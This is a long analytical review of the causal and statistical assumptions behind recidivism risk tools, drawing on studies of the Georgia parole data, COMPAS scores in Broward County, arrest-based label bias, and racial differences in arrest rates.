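A randomized trial satisfies the no-unmeasured-confounders assumption because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. Without randomization, the assumption is often implausible. In a study of sex and law school admissions, it implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who did apply. In the 1950s, many of those men would not have gone to college at all if they had been born female.

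For their proofs, Fawkes and colleagues assume that ignorability holds for sex in the whole population, where birth sex is close to random. They find that it still holds among the people in a dataset only if switching a person's sex would multiply their chance of being in the data by the same factor, whatever their other characteristics. A census or a random sample meets this condition, but any other dataset would meet it only by coincidence.

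Data can sometimes rule out the assumption of no unmeasured confounders. The Adult dataset, a standard test for fairness methods, consists of people in the US census who meet certain conditions, such as working more than zero hours. Men are about 2.1 times as likely as women to be in it. But a woman who meets the conditions is already certain to be included, so changing her sex cannot make her 2.1 times as likely to be included. No causal model of the usual kind can therefore give the right counterfactuals for these data. If predictions are fair according to such a model, that guarantees only that they have the same distribution for men and women.

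Arrest data would fail for the same reason if the police arrested one group more often overall but were certain to arrest some people in the other. The proofs don't formally cover race, because the researchers think ignorability is false for race even in the whole population. Children of different races are born into families with different levels of education and wealth, so comparing them is not like comparing randomly assigned groups. Selection is an additional problem for arrest data.

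### Giving Black defendants white defendants' features

In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, Richard Berk, Arun Kumar Kuchibhotla and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen try to avoid deciding which differences between the races are fair. They forecast the risk of Black defendants as if those defendants were white. Their data cover arrests for violent crime among 300,000 people in a large American city during the 21 months after release.

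The researchers train the model on white defendants only. It flags 28% of them, although the police later arrest just 7.5% for violence. The model flags so many because the researchers treat a missed violent offender as eight times as bad as a false alarm. The same model flags 41% of Black defendants, while the police later arrest 11% for violence. Race played no part in the training, so the higher flag rate must come from differences in the features. For example, Black defendants were younger on average and had more prior arrests for violence.

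The researchers then change the features. They look for a function T that turns the distribution of Black defendants' features into that of white defendants while changing them as little as possible:

minimize E[‖X − T(X)‖²], where T(X) must have the white distribution.

In one illustration, a Black 18-year-old with three prior robbery arrests and a first arrest at 14 might get the features of a white 20-year-old with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16. The model then makes its forecast from the new features.

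The final forecasts can be "no violent arrest", "violent arrest", or both when neither can be ruled out. The proportions were 58%, 3% and 39% for both white and Black defendants. With the approximation needed for new cases, the figures for Black defendants were 54%, 3% and 43%. The method leaves the forecasts for white defendants unchanged and gives Black defendants nearly the same distribution.

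Whether the forecasts are *accurate* for a world in which the police treat Black people like white people is a separate question. For that, the researchers need each Black defendant's new features to be the ones that person would have had if white. They also need

Y(r, x) ⊥ R, X(r*),

where R is the person's actual race, X(r*) the features they would have had as a member of race r*, and Y(r, x) the outcome if the police treated them as a person of race r with features x. This rules out hidden factors associated with both race and arrest, as well as hidden common causes of a person's features and arrest. Berk and colleagues concede that, given the role of race in so many institutions, denying such links would "strain credibility".

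In the running example, suppose the file records only crime type, which is the same for everyone. A model trained on B then gives everybody a score of 36%. But the police in this county already treat people in the same area alike, so treating members of A like members of B would leave A's rate at 51%. The score of 36% would be right for A only if A also had B's distribution of areas, which is the situation VanderWeele and Robinson ask about.

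It also doesn't help much that the two races' features were fairly similar to begin with. The researchers explain this by calling arrest a "winnowing process" that leaves mostly young, unemployed men with a police record, whatever their race. But similar records don't imply similar hidden factors. In the county with 1,000 people in each group, winnowing made two equally law-abiding groups less alike.

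Aliverti, Lum and colleagues (2018), in *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, take a related approach to the COMPAS data, removing from each feature the part that race can predict linearly. They use the same technique on brain scans to remove differences between scanners, which could mislead a model because hospitals with more disease may use different machines. The two uses have different justifications. A scanner doesn't make anyone ill, but race may predict rearrest because people of color are more likely to live in poverty. Aliverti and colleagues acknowledge that removing race could therefore lead a model to underestimate risk. They defend equal treatment of the groups on ethical grounds, since it is hard to know how much of the gap in rearrest comes from policing and how much from offending.

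### Controlling for too much

Researchers who worry about hidden factors tend to add every variable they can find. This can lead to included-variable bias, where an analyst adjusts for a variable that carries the effect under study, which makes that effect look smaller than it is. Health researchers call this overcontrolling.

In 2015, a federal judge ruled that the US Justice Department had failed to prove that a sheriff in Alamance County, North Carolina, discriminated against Latinos. One of the department's experts had used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected a driver's chance of getting a warning, a citation or an arrest. The judge rejected the comparison partly because the expert hadn't controlled for the severity of the driver's conduct or for how the driver behaved towards the police.

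Kohler-Hausmann points out that officers learn such things after seeing the driver. A driver may be hostile because the officer was, and an officer who wants to justify an arrest may record "furtive" movements. Adjusting for what the officer wrote down could therefore hide discrimination by that officer. The judge still had a point, because drivers who commit worse offenses should expect worse outcomes, and leaving out severity could create a false impression of bias. For speeding, a radar reading would avoid both errors because it doesn't depend on the officer's judgment, but few offenses have such a measure.

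Whether to adjust for a variable depends on the question. An analyst has to adjust for area to find out whether officers treat people in the same area alike. But if the question is whether the police patrol A's areas more heavily, adjusting for area would remove the difference the analyst wants to measure. Some methods make the choice explicit by dividing the effect of race into separate paths. Phenomenal World (2019) describes these methods as keeping only the effects that run along paths deemed fair, so someone still has to decide which paths are fair. Fawkes and colleagues show that selection into the data can violate an assumption generally needed to estimate these effects.

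Adjusting for crime type can also hide part of the effect of race. Federal law used to punish a gram of crack cocaine as severely as 100 grams of powder cocaine. An analyst who compared only people convicted over the same drug would miss any racial gap that this rule created. In recidivism data, the recorded crime type is often a charge that police officers and prosecutors chose. If race influenced their choice, comparing people with the same charge removes part of its effect.

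## Whether these factors predict rearrest once race and crime type are known

An analyst can test the stability form without deciding whether income or neighborhood is a cause or a consequence of race. The stability form is false if, among people of the same race with the same type of crime, those with jobs, diplomas or better-off neighbors have fewer new arrests.

Testing this requires a file that records race, crime type, rearrest and the three factors, and few do. ProPublica's Broward County file has none of the three factors. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* uses the largest public database on prisoner recidivism in the United States, which covers people released in 1994. That database doesn't include employment history or whether a prisoner finished high school.

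### The Georgia parole data

In 2021, the National Institute of Justice offered $723,000 in prizes for forecasts of rearrest among people whom Georgia had released on parole between 2013 and 2015. The public file covers about 25,800 of them. Its codebook, in the National Institute of Justice's *Putting the results into context*, confirms that it records race, type of crime and most of the factors at issue:

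| Factor | What the file records |
|---|---|
| Race | Black or white only |
| Type of crime | Violent sexual, other violent, property, drug or other |
| Education | No high school diploma, diploma, or some college, at prison entry |
| Location | One of 25 areas of Georgia, at release |
| Work | Share of days employed and jobs per year, while on parole |
| Income | Nothing |

The outcome is a new arrest for a felony or misdemeanor within three years, which 58% of these people had.

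If a model has only race and crime type, age and criminal record are also hidden factors, and both strongly predict rearrest in these data. Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, fitted a model to all the variables in the file, including race and offense type. In that model, the odds of rearrest for people aged 48 or older at release were about a fifth of those for otherwise similar people in the youngest group. The stability form is therefore false for a model that uses only race and crime type, whatever is true of income.

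If a model omits defendants' ages and criminal records, a developer can easily add them, because courts have this information. It is harder to determine whether income, location and education then improve the prediction of rearrest any further, and most of the available evidence is about this question.

### Work and income

Work looks like the strongest of the factors. Ingram and colleagues used a lasso, a regression that shrinks all its coefficients and sets the weakest to zero. The coefficient on the share of days employed was −1.57, the second largest in the model. Among people with the same race, offense type and other recorded characteristics, the odds of rearrest for someone who worked throughout parole were about 21% of the odds for someone who never worked. If the person who never worked had a 70% risk of rearrest, the one who always worked would have a 33% risk. Each additional job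 per year was associated with 60% higher odds, which may be because frequent job changes reflect instability.

Wilson, Lowder and colleagues (2021), in *National Institute of Justice's Forecasting Recidivism Challenge*, also included race and offense type in their models. For predicting arrests in the second year, jobs per year and days employed were the most useful variables after the team's first-year forecast.

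But the work figures have a serious flaw. For people with a new arrest, they stop at the date of that arrest, so they partly reflect the outcome the models are meant to predict. Suppose two people each find a job 60 days after release and keep it. The police arrest one of them on day 90, and that person's share of days employed is 33%. The other has no new arrest in three years of parole, and has a share of 95%. Jobs per year has the same problem, because one job in 90 days is about four a year, while one job in three years is a third of a job a year. A model could have large coefficients on both variables even if work were unrelated to rearrest.

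The National Institute of Justice withheld these variables for the people to be forecast in the first round, on the grounds that such activities take time to build up. But the figures it released for the later rounds covered the time up to the end of supervision or the date of arrest, so the flaw also affects the second- and third-year forecasts. A cleaner test would measure work over the first three months for everyone who had no arrest in that time, and count only later arrests. Timing may not fully explain such a large coefficient, but these models can't show how much of it would remain after correcting for timing.

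Income is harder to study because the file doesn't record it. The nearest substitute is an area's income per person. Sevigny, Johnson and Greathouse (2021), in *Predicting Recidivism Fairly*, added it to a lasso that forecasts arrests in the first year, along with the area's poverty and unemployment rates. Income per person ranged from about $17,800 to $42,300 across the 25 areas. The lasso dropped all three variables. This is weak evidence about parolees' own incomes, since parolees in a rich area may be poor.

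Experiments and natural experiments can provide better evidence. If a job, a benefit or a training place is assigned at random, the people who get it and those who don't will have the same mix of races and offenses, apart from random differences. If their rearrest rates differ overall, they must also differ within at least one combination of race and offense type. The stability form is then false for the people in the experiment, even if the researchers never adjusted for race or offense.

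Sevigny and colleagues cite a 2016 systematic review by Newton and others of experimental evidence on job training. It found particularly good results for younger and higher-risk parolees, and for those who got help soon after release. The reviewers warned that training needs other local services and opportunities to work well, which suggests that access to training is a hidden factor in some places. The review doesn't show how much a higher income would change the risk of rearrest, because training may also affect routines, contacts and supervision.

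### Education

Raw figures make education look important. *Rethinking recidivism through a causal lens* (2020) sorts people released from prison in North Carolina into three clusters with similar characteristics. The cluster with the most schooling has the lowest recidivism:

| Cluster | Average schooling | Recidivism | Average age | Married | Property crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 years | 45% | 25.1 | 17% | 85% |
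| 2 | 9.9 years | 36% | 23.5 | 18% | 19% |
| 3 | 12.4 years | 26% | 29.4 | 69% | 24% |

However, this comparison does not hold race or crime type fixed. People in the third cluster are also older and much more likely to be married, and far fewer of them committed property crimes than in the first. The first two clusters have almost the same schooling but differ by nine points in recidivism, so something other than schooling must matter substantially.

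In the Georgia data, education adds very little once a model includes the other variables. Sevigny and colleagues report standardized coefficients, which show the effect of a change of one standard deviation. The coefficient for having no high school diploma was −0.026, so if anything people without one were slightly less likely to have a new arrest. The coefficient for being aged 18 to 22 was 0.284, about eleven times as large in magnitude. Education also isn't among the 11 variables with the largest coefficients in Ingram and colleagues' model.

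These results offer some reassurance to a developer whose model already includes detailed criminal histories, but they are less relevant to a model with only race and crime type. People who left school early may also have been first arrested early, so education may add less to a model that already includes prior arrests. Without prior arrests, education might well have had a larger coefficient. Sevigny and colleagues included race and dozens of other characteristics among the lasso's candidate variables, but left out the type of conviction, in part because about 13% of the records lack it and it overlaps with other variables.

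These coefficients also can't show whether education in prison or on parole works. In the same model, people whose parole terms required no classes in cognitive skills or education had slightly fewer new arrests. This doesn't show that the classes are harmful, because the parole board probably requires them of people it already considers likely to struggle. To find out whether the classes help, researchers would need something other than the board's judgment to determine who attends.

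### Location

Researchers have also tried many measures of location on the Georgia data, with modest results. Sevigny and colleagues added 67 measures of the 25 areas, from air pollution to the number of coffee shops, and the lasso kept 12. People had fewer new arrests in areas with more jails and in areas with more ozone, but more new arrests in areas with more four-year colleges. The researchers call some of these results perplexing and suspect that the measures stand in for unobserved factors.

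With only 25 areas, we can't estimate separate effects for 67 measures, because many different combinations of them would describe the same differences between areas. We can test whether the area as a whole helps to predict rearrest, but not what ozone adds. Wilson and colleagues tried more than 100 area measures and found that fewer than 10 were important. Those were mostly about family income, employment, housing costs and dependents, which are more plausible predictors than ozone, but they weren't among the strongest.

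The areas are also very large, each combining neighboring census areas and containing at least 100,000 people. In the running example, suppose the file recorded only a defendant's region, and every region had the same mix of high-unemployment neighborhoods. Region would then add nothing to the prediction, even though living in a high-unemployment neighborhood doubles the risk. Both teams think smaller areas might have predicted rearrest better.

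Research on smaller neighborhoods does suggest that where people live helps predict recidivism. The Duddon Evidence to Policy Research Team's *Predicting Recidivism in Georgia Using Lasso Regression Models with Several New Constructs* (2022) describes a 2006 study by Kubrin and Stewart, who found more recidivism among people returning to poor and disadvantaged neighborhoods, even after adjusting for individual characteristics. It also describes later work by Tillyer and Vose, who found that individual characteristics had more influence than the environment. These findings are compatible because a neighborhood can have less influence than individual characteristics and still have some, whereas the stability form requires it to have none.

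The same report cites a finding by Wang, Han and others that models built in one place tend to predict less well in another. We would expect this if hidden circumstances differ between places, as they do between the two counties in the running example. It isn't proof, because a model can also predict poorly in a new place if its training data included few people like those who live there.

A person's address could predict arrests because it reflects something else, such as having family nearby or being unable to afford to move, or because the police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily. Evidence on people who move helps with the first problem, especially if they didn't choose to move, for example because a hurricane destroyed their homes. *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) cites work by Kirk as emerging evidence that moving to a new neighborhood after release reduces recidivism.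 If chance decided who moved, the argument about experiments applies here too, and location would violate the stability form for those people.

### Neighborhoods in Broward County

Jabri's own study is closer to the test we want because it links defendants to much smaller areas. Jabri obtained addresses from the Broward County clerk for 4,775 Black, white and Hispanic men in ProPublica's data, and matched the addresses to census tracts. The data for each tract included the shares of residents who were Black, Hispanic, poor, college-educated and in the labor force.

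One part of the study asks whether these measures improve predictions of rearrest within two years. Jabri fitted models with and without them and tested each on people it hadn't seen. The measure of success was a pseudo R-squared, which is zero for a model that does no better than giving everyone the same risk. These are the results with the data split into five parts, and into ten:

| Model | Five parts | Ten parts |
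|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| Without tract measures | 0.094 | 0.095 |
| Without prior offenses | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Without age | 0.060 | 0.061 |

The tract measures added almost nothing, while age and prior offenses added a lot. These models adjusted for the severity of the charge but not for race or type of crime. Adding race could have reduced the contribution of the tract measures further, since a tract's racial makeup is a partial proxy for a resident's race.

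In the other part of the study, Jabri used data on half of the men to estimate how the COMPAS score varied with the tract measures among people with similar ages, charges and records. Jabri then subtracted this estimated variation from the other half's scores and labeled the same number of those men high risk as before.

| | Original score | Tract-linked part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all men | 62.8% | 62.5% |
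| Correct predictions, Black men | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Correct predictions, white men | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| False positive rate, Black men | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate, white men | 21.9% | 27.1% |

The tract-linked part of the score raised overall accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or at most about seven of the roughly 2,400 men in the test, which could easily be chance. (The introduction gives even smaller figures, which don't match the tables.) Accuracy changed so little because a gain for white men offset a loss for Black men. But the tract-linked part widened the racial gap in false positive rates from 20 percentage points to 29, and it accounted for about a fifth of the gap in average scores between Black and white men.

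Jabri concludes that neighborhood data barely improve predictions and substantially widen racial disparities. That is a fair warning about any tool that uses such data, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if COMPAS stopped asking about neighborhoods. According to Northpointe's manual, the recidivism scores don't use those questions. The part of the score that varies with a man's tract may instead come from his answers about school, work or drugs. Jabri acknowledges that the tract measures would reflect any such inputs that vary by neighborhood.

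The measures that Jabri subtracted also include the racial makeup of the tract. Any adjustment that lowers the scores of people in mostly Black tracts will tend to narrow the racial gap, so the surprising part is how much the gap narrowed given how little accuracy fell.

The three Georgia papers don't offer a similar comparison. None reports a model before and after adding education, area or work, so they don't show that these factors closed the gap between races. Race has little weight in their models. Sevigny and colleagues' lasso dropped it, and Wilson and colleagues found it among the 30 most important variables only in the second year, with a low weight. This suggests that risk is similar across races among people with the same detailed records, which is a different claim from the stability form. Joshi still found a racial gap in false positive rates in models trained on the same data,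 with all these variables available.

### Time to rearrest by race

Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, look for hidden factors less directly. They use ProPublica's data and reason that if the COMPAS score captures everything that matters, Black and white defendants in the same risk category should reoffend at the same pace.

Within the low, medium and high categories, they compared how long people of each race went without a new arrest. They used the log-rank test, which can include people whose follow-up ended early, for example because they went back to custody without a new offense. They found no significant difference between the races over the first seven months, but they did find one with longer follow-up, mainly among people in the low category. They suggest that the effects of unequal access to housing, jobs and social support may build up over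 time.

The data support a weaker conclusion than this, though it may be right. The study holds the risk category fixed, not race and crime type. The low category covers scores from 1 to 4, so if Black defendants in it score 3 or 4 more often than white defendants, they will have more new arrests even if the individual scores capture everything relevant to rearrest. The framework also assumes that the category fully represents a defendant's age, record and other recorded characteristics, which seems implausible for a variable with three values. Some of the difference in new arrests may therefore come from recorded characteristics.

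The seven-month threshold also doesn't show that disadvantages accumulate. Suppose a category has 1,000 people of each race, 24% of one group and 20% of the other have a new arrest within two years, and each group's rate of new arrests is constant over time. After seven months, about 7.7% and 6.3% would have a new arrest. With this many people, that difference is too small to be statistically significant, but the difference after two years is significant, so a gap that exists from the first day can seem to appear later.

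Even finding no racial differences at all wouldn't establish the stability form, because Han and colleagues' test can detect only hidden factors that affect the races differently or are more common in one of them.

### Why small gains in accuracy don't establish independence

Most of these studies measure how much a factor improves predictions across the whole group studied. This can make a factor look unimportant even if it greatly improves predictions for some people.

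The share of correct predictions is the least sensitive measure. Suppose the risks in the running example were half as high, 30% in high-unemployment areas and 15% elsewhere. With a cutoff of 50%, a model would predict no rearrest for anyone, with or without data on where they live. Adding the area wouldn't change its accuracy, even though people in high-unemployment areas have twice the risk of people elsewhere. Similarly, nobody in Wilson and colleagues' third-year forecasts had a risk above 50%, so better forecasts could have changed a prediction only by moving someone across that line.

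The judges of the Georgia competition used the Brier score, which is the average squared loss, and this is a better measure for the purpose. If a model gives the true risk for every combination of its inputs, adding the hidden factor C reduces the Brier score by exactly

E[(P(Y = 1 | X, Z, C) − P(Y = 1 | X, Z))²].

This is the average squared correction to people's risk estimates. It is zero only if the corrections are zero for essentially everyone, which is the stability form. Because the corrections are squared, even important ones produce small numbers. In the original running example, adding the area corrects the risk estimates by 6 to 24 percentage points, but the Brier score improves by only 7%, from 0.240 to 0.224.

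A reduction of 0.001 would seem negligible to most developers. It could mean that everyone's estimated risk was off by about 3 points, or that the estimates were exactly right for 99% of people and off by 32 points for the remaining 1%. The average is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter to a judge who sees someone in that 1%.

The Georgia results show that any one factor can improve the score only a little. Wilson and colleagues' first-year forecasts average about 30%, and assigning everyone that risk would give a Brier score of 0.21. Sevigny and colleagues scored 0.192 for men and 0.156 for women, or about 0.19 overall, and came third in their category for average accuracy. So a model that could draw on age, criminal record, education and 67 measures of place reduced the score by only about a tenth. Yet forecasts from the same data can separate people by risk quite well.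 When Wilson and colleagues sorted parolees into ten equal groups by forecast, 8% of the lowest group and 54% of the highest had a new arrest in the first year.

Jabri found a gain in pseudo R-squared of 0.003. On the usual definition, that is roughly what we would see if knowing the tract changed a typical man's estimated risk by 3 points. This average effect is small but not zero, and the tract may matter much more for some men and not at all for others. But the gain was zero when Jabri split the data into ten parts, so the study doesn't confirm that the tract matters either, and a weak factor is hard to tell from an irrelevant one with only a few thousand people.

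The same caution applies to variables that a lasso drops. A lasso drops a variable when including it improves the fit too little to offset the penalty. If two variables carry much the same information, it may keep one and drop the other. Sevigny and colleagues' lasso dropped area income, but this doesn't show that area income and rearrest are independent, even given everything else in the model.

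The Georgia data would allow a more direct test than any in these papers. Excluding people whose offense is missing, the two races and five types of crime form ten groups averaging about 2,200 people each. Within each group, an analyst could compare the rearrest rates of people with different levels of education or from different areas. If the three levels of education were equally common, a difference of more than about 5 percentage points between two of them would be unlikely to occur by chance in a group of average size. Repeating the comparison among people of similar age and criminal record would show whether education and area still help predict rearrest when a developer already knows those facts.

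## Whether arrest records track reoffending equally well everywhere

The Georgia data can show at most whether education and area help to predict rearrest. Judges want to know about reoffending, and location can affect rearrest in two ways. It may influence whether someone commits another offense, and it may influence whether the police make an arrest for it. Write B = 1 for a person who reoffends. If the police never arrest anyone who hasn't offended, then

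P(Y = 1) = P(B = 1) × P(Y = 1 | B = 1).

Courts can observe how often people are rearrested, which is the product on the left, but not the two factors on the right.

### Two areas with the same rate of offending

The running example never specified why 60% of people in high-unemployment areas have a new arrest, against 30% elsewhere. Suppose that people offend equally often in both, and that the police patrol the high-unemployment areas more heavily:

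| Area | Share who reoffend | Chance that the police arrest a reoffender | Rearrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High unemployment | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| Elsewhere | 75% | 40% | 30% |

A model that includes the area gives scores of 60% or 30%, depending on the area. These scores are calibrated for arrest, and no hidden factor would improve them, so the stability form of the assumption holds. But a judge who reads them as risks of reoffending will believe that one defendant is twice as dangerous as another who is equally dangerous. The crudest model, which uses only crime type and gives everyone 43.5%, avoids this error.

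Someone who knew a person's area and the chance that a reoffender there is arrested could work out the area's reoffending rate. Dividing the 60% rearrest rate in high-unemployment areas by an 80% chance of arrest gives 75%, and so does dividing the 30% rate elsewhere by a 40% chance. But arrest data don't include those chances. The same rearrest rates would result if 75% of people reoffended in high-unemployment areas and 37.5% elsewhere, and the police arrested 80% of reoffenders in both.

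False positive rates also change. If the court flags everyone from high-unemployment areas, the rates are 57% for group A and 12.5% for group B when measured against rearrest. They are 70% and 20% when measured against reoffending, because a quarter of the people in each area don't reoffend. An audit based on arrests would understate the racial gap here.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that evaluators often call a rearrest tool objective because it makes the same prediction for two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record. This is weak evidence of objectivity if one of them was more likely to be arrested for the same conduct. The paper adds that this bias in arrests is very hard to measure and depends heavily on the type of crime and the location.

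### When adding location makes predictions of offending worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a variable can make a model worse when the label is a distorted measure of what the developer cares about. Developers commonly assume that an extra variable cannot hurt, since a model can ignore it if it is useless.

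Two people might each have three past arrests, but one lives where the police make an arrest for half of all offenses and the other where they do so for a quarter. The first has probably committed about six offenses and the second about twelve, so the second is more likely to offend again. A model trained on arrests will still tend to give the first person the higher risk score. Past arrests depend partly on luck, and people's behavior changes, so the model also relies on the neighborhood's average arrest rate, which is higher where the police make more arrests.

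In the appendix to a 2023 preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analyze a simple linear model in which policing affects arrests and people's behavior persists over time. Even if neighborhood has no effect on behavior in this model, it covaries positively with future arrests and negatively with future offending when past arrests are held fixed. With their simulation settings, the two covariances are about 0.31 and −0.06.

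The general result compares two models trained to predict rearrest, one with recorded features X and one that also has an extra variable L, such as location. Call their scores S₁ and S₂. If we judge both by their squared error in predicting *reoffending*, adding L changes the error by

E[(S₂ − B)²] − E[(S₁ − B)²] = E[Var(S₂ | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(S₂, B | X)].

The first term on the right is the error added when the new scores differ among people with the same X, and it is never negative. The second is the reduction in error, which occurs only if higher scores go with more offending among those people. If the new scores are unrelated to offending or fall as it rises, adding L makes the predictions worse.

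That condition is sufficient but not necessary. When L is a yes-or-no variable that shifts everyone's score by the same amount, the formula implies that adding it makes predictions of offending worse whenever the difference in offending is less than half the difference in rearrest. In the running example, the rearrest rates differ by 30 points, so including the area improves these predictions only if offending differs by more than 15 points. A developer could therefore be right that people in one area offend more and still make the predictions worse by including the area.

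Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then analyzed data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019, all recorded as Black or non-Hispanic white. Their simple model predicts a future arrest from age and the number of past arrests. Their complex model adds whether the current arrest was made in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

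Nobody knows which of these people reoffended, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of reoffending whose log-odds are

−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × (1 if the area is high-policing, otherwise 0).

ρ is the assumed difference in offending between high-policing and ordinary areas, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if arrested in an ordinary area. If ρ is −0.5, the same person has a 31% chance in a high-policing area.

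For a range of values of ρ, the researchers measured how often a model gives a higher score to a person who reoffends than to one who doesn't. The simple model did better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive.

This sensitivity analysis can't establish which model is better in the real county, because that depends on ρ, and there are reasons to expect either sign. If the districts differ mainly in policing, ρ should be negative, for the reason illustrated by the two people with three arrests. But the researchers identify high-policing districts by their number of arrests, which may be high because more people offend there. Research on neighborhoods also gives some reason to think that surroundings affect reoffending, so ρ could be positive.

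Their other case study is more conclusive because the data include the true outcome. Some US health systems try to find the sickest patients for extra care by using a tool that predicts medical spending. The researchers trained one model with 150 variables and another with 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the program had, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The public data are synthetic but approximate the patterns in the original records, so the effect can occur in realistic data, though medical spending may not be distorted in the same way as arrests.

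The result also complicates a proposal by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, she recalls that when she was a public defender in New Orleans, three past arrests suggested something unusual about a white man but meant little for a Black man, because the police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things". She argues that an algorithm should be allowed to weigh past arrests differently by race, which would lower Black defendants' scores if their arrests are less predictive. But if the police make future arrests in the same way, a model trained on those arrests may raise Black defendants' scores instead. The proposal is safer when the model predicts something the police have less influence over. Mayson cites developers who found that past misdemeanor convictions were less predictive of later arrests for serious crimes among people of color than among white people.

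### Arrest rates for violent crime

Many researchers think arrests for violence are such an outcome. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this with reports that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often an incident led to an arrest:

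| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

The police were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black, by a wide margin for robbery and assault. The usual worry about arrest data is the opposite, that police are more likely to arrest Black offenders.

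Much of the gap comes from where the offenses happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. In both places, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounts for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, which creates a statewide gap of 20 points. Detroit has the same effect in Michigan. Across the 16 states, the average gap within a state is 6 points for simple assault, less than half the overall gap.

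Location is therefore a hidden factor in who is recorded as reoffending, as well as in who reoffends. Suppose a defendant in Memphis and one in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing exactly one simple assault. Their chances of rearrest are about 10% and 22%. A tool trained on data from both cities would underestimate the risk in Memphis, and if the data included the city, it would rate the Nashville defendant as about twice as risky. The distortion is smaller for people who offend repeatedly, because the police have more chances to arrest them. If each defendant committed three assaults, each with the same independent chance of arrest as the single assault, the police would arrest the Memphis defendant at least once in 59% of cases and the Nashville defendant in 90%.

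Arrest rates also differ by crime type. Averaged across states, the police made an arrest in about 29% of rapes and 63% of aggravated assaults. If 20% of people with a record for each offense committed it once more, about 6% of those with a rape record and 13% of those with an assault record would be rearrested for it. A model that uses crime type would then predict about half as much risk for people with a rape record.

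Fogliato and colleagues also tried to adjust for the circumstances of each incident, such as weapons, injuries, and whether the victim knew the offender. After adjustment, the odds of arrest for robbery were about 27% higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. The odds were only 3% to 4% higher for assaults, and did not differ significantly for rape or murder. The estimates also depended on which incidents were included. White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this association was weaker or even reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers conclude that their regression doesn't support any causal claim about race.

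There are two possible explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't separate these explanations, and some of the variation may come from differences in how agencies record crimes.

The main limitation is that the data cover only crimes known to the police. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019, according to a national survey the researchers cite. If the reporting rate differs between places or races, the true chance that an offense leads to arrest may differ in ways the table doesn't show. The data also count most Hispanic people as white and don't show which arrests were wrongful.

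### The surveillance ceiling

Heavy policing distorts the features as well as the label, since prior arrests and pending charges accumulate faster where there are more police. Pollanen argues in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) that this limits how accurately any tool can identify the few people who will commit violence.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a tool is to flag a person who will have the outcome than one who won't. Multiplying the base odds by this ratio gives the odds that a flag is correct. If 3% of released defendants are rearrested for violence, the base odds are 3 to 97, so a flag is right half the time only if the ratio is about 32. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6. COMPAS has a ratio of 4.3 in Broward County, so at a 3% base rate its high-risk flag would be correct about 12% of the time.

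The "surveillance ceiling" is a theorem about two groups, one more heavily policed. It has these premises:

- Both groups have the same rate of violence.
- The tool counts yes-or-no risk markers, such as prior arrests, and flags anyone who has enough of them.
- Among people who will be violent, each marker is equally common in both groups.
- Among people who won't be, each marker is more common in the heavily policed group.
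- The markers are independent of each other, given the group and the outcome.

It follows that the tool flags more harmless people in the heavily policed group while catching the same share of violent ones, so its flags there are less often correct. Pollanen illustrates this with ten moderately correlated markers, each present in 15% of harmless people in one group and 35% in the other:

| | Less policed | More policed |
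|---|---|---|
| Violent people flagged | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Harmless people flagged | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Flags that are correct, at a base rate of 3% | 64% | 11% |

The third premise looks the least realistic, because police who record more about harmless people presumably record more about violent people too. But the premise matters little in this example. Even if the tool flagged every violent person in the more policed group, the likelihood ratio would be only 6.8, and 17% of the flags would be correct.

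"Ceiling" is a somewhat misleading name, though, because a stricter cutoff can raise the share of correct flags. Suppose the markers were independent, each present in 68% of violent people, and the tool flagged only people with all ten. About 96% of its flags in the more policed group would be correct, but it would flag only 2% of violent people. Heavy policing worsens the trade-off between correct flags and missed offenders. Recording the area would let a developer choose a separate cutoff for each group, but it wouldn't restore the information that the markers have lost.

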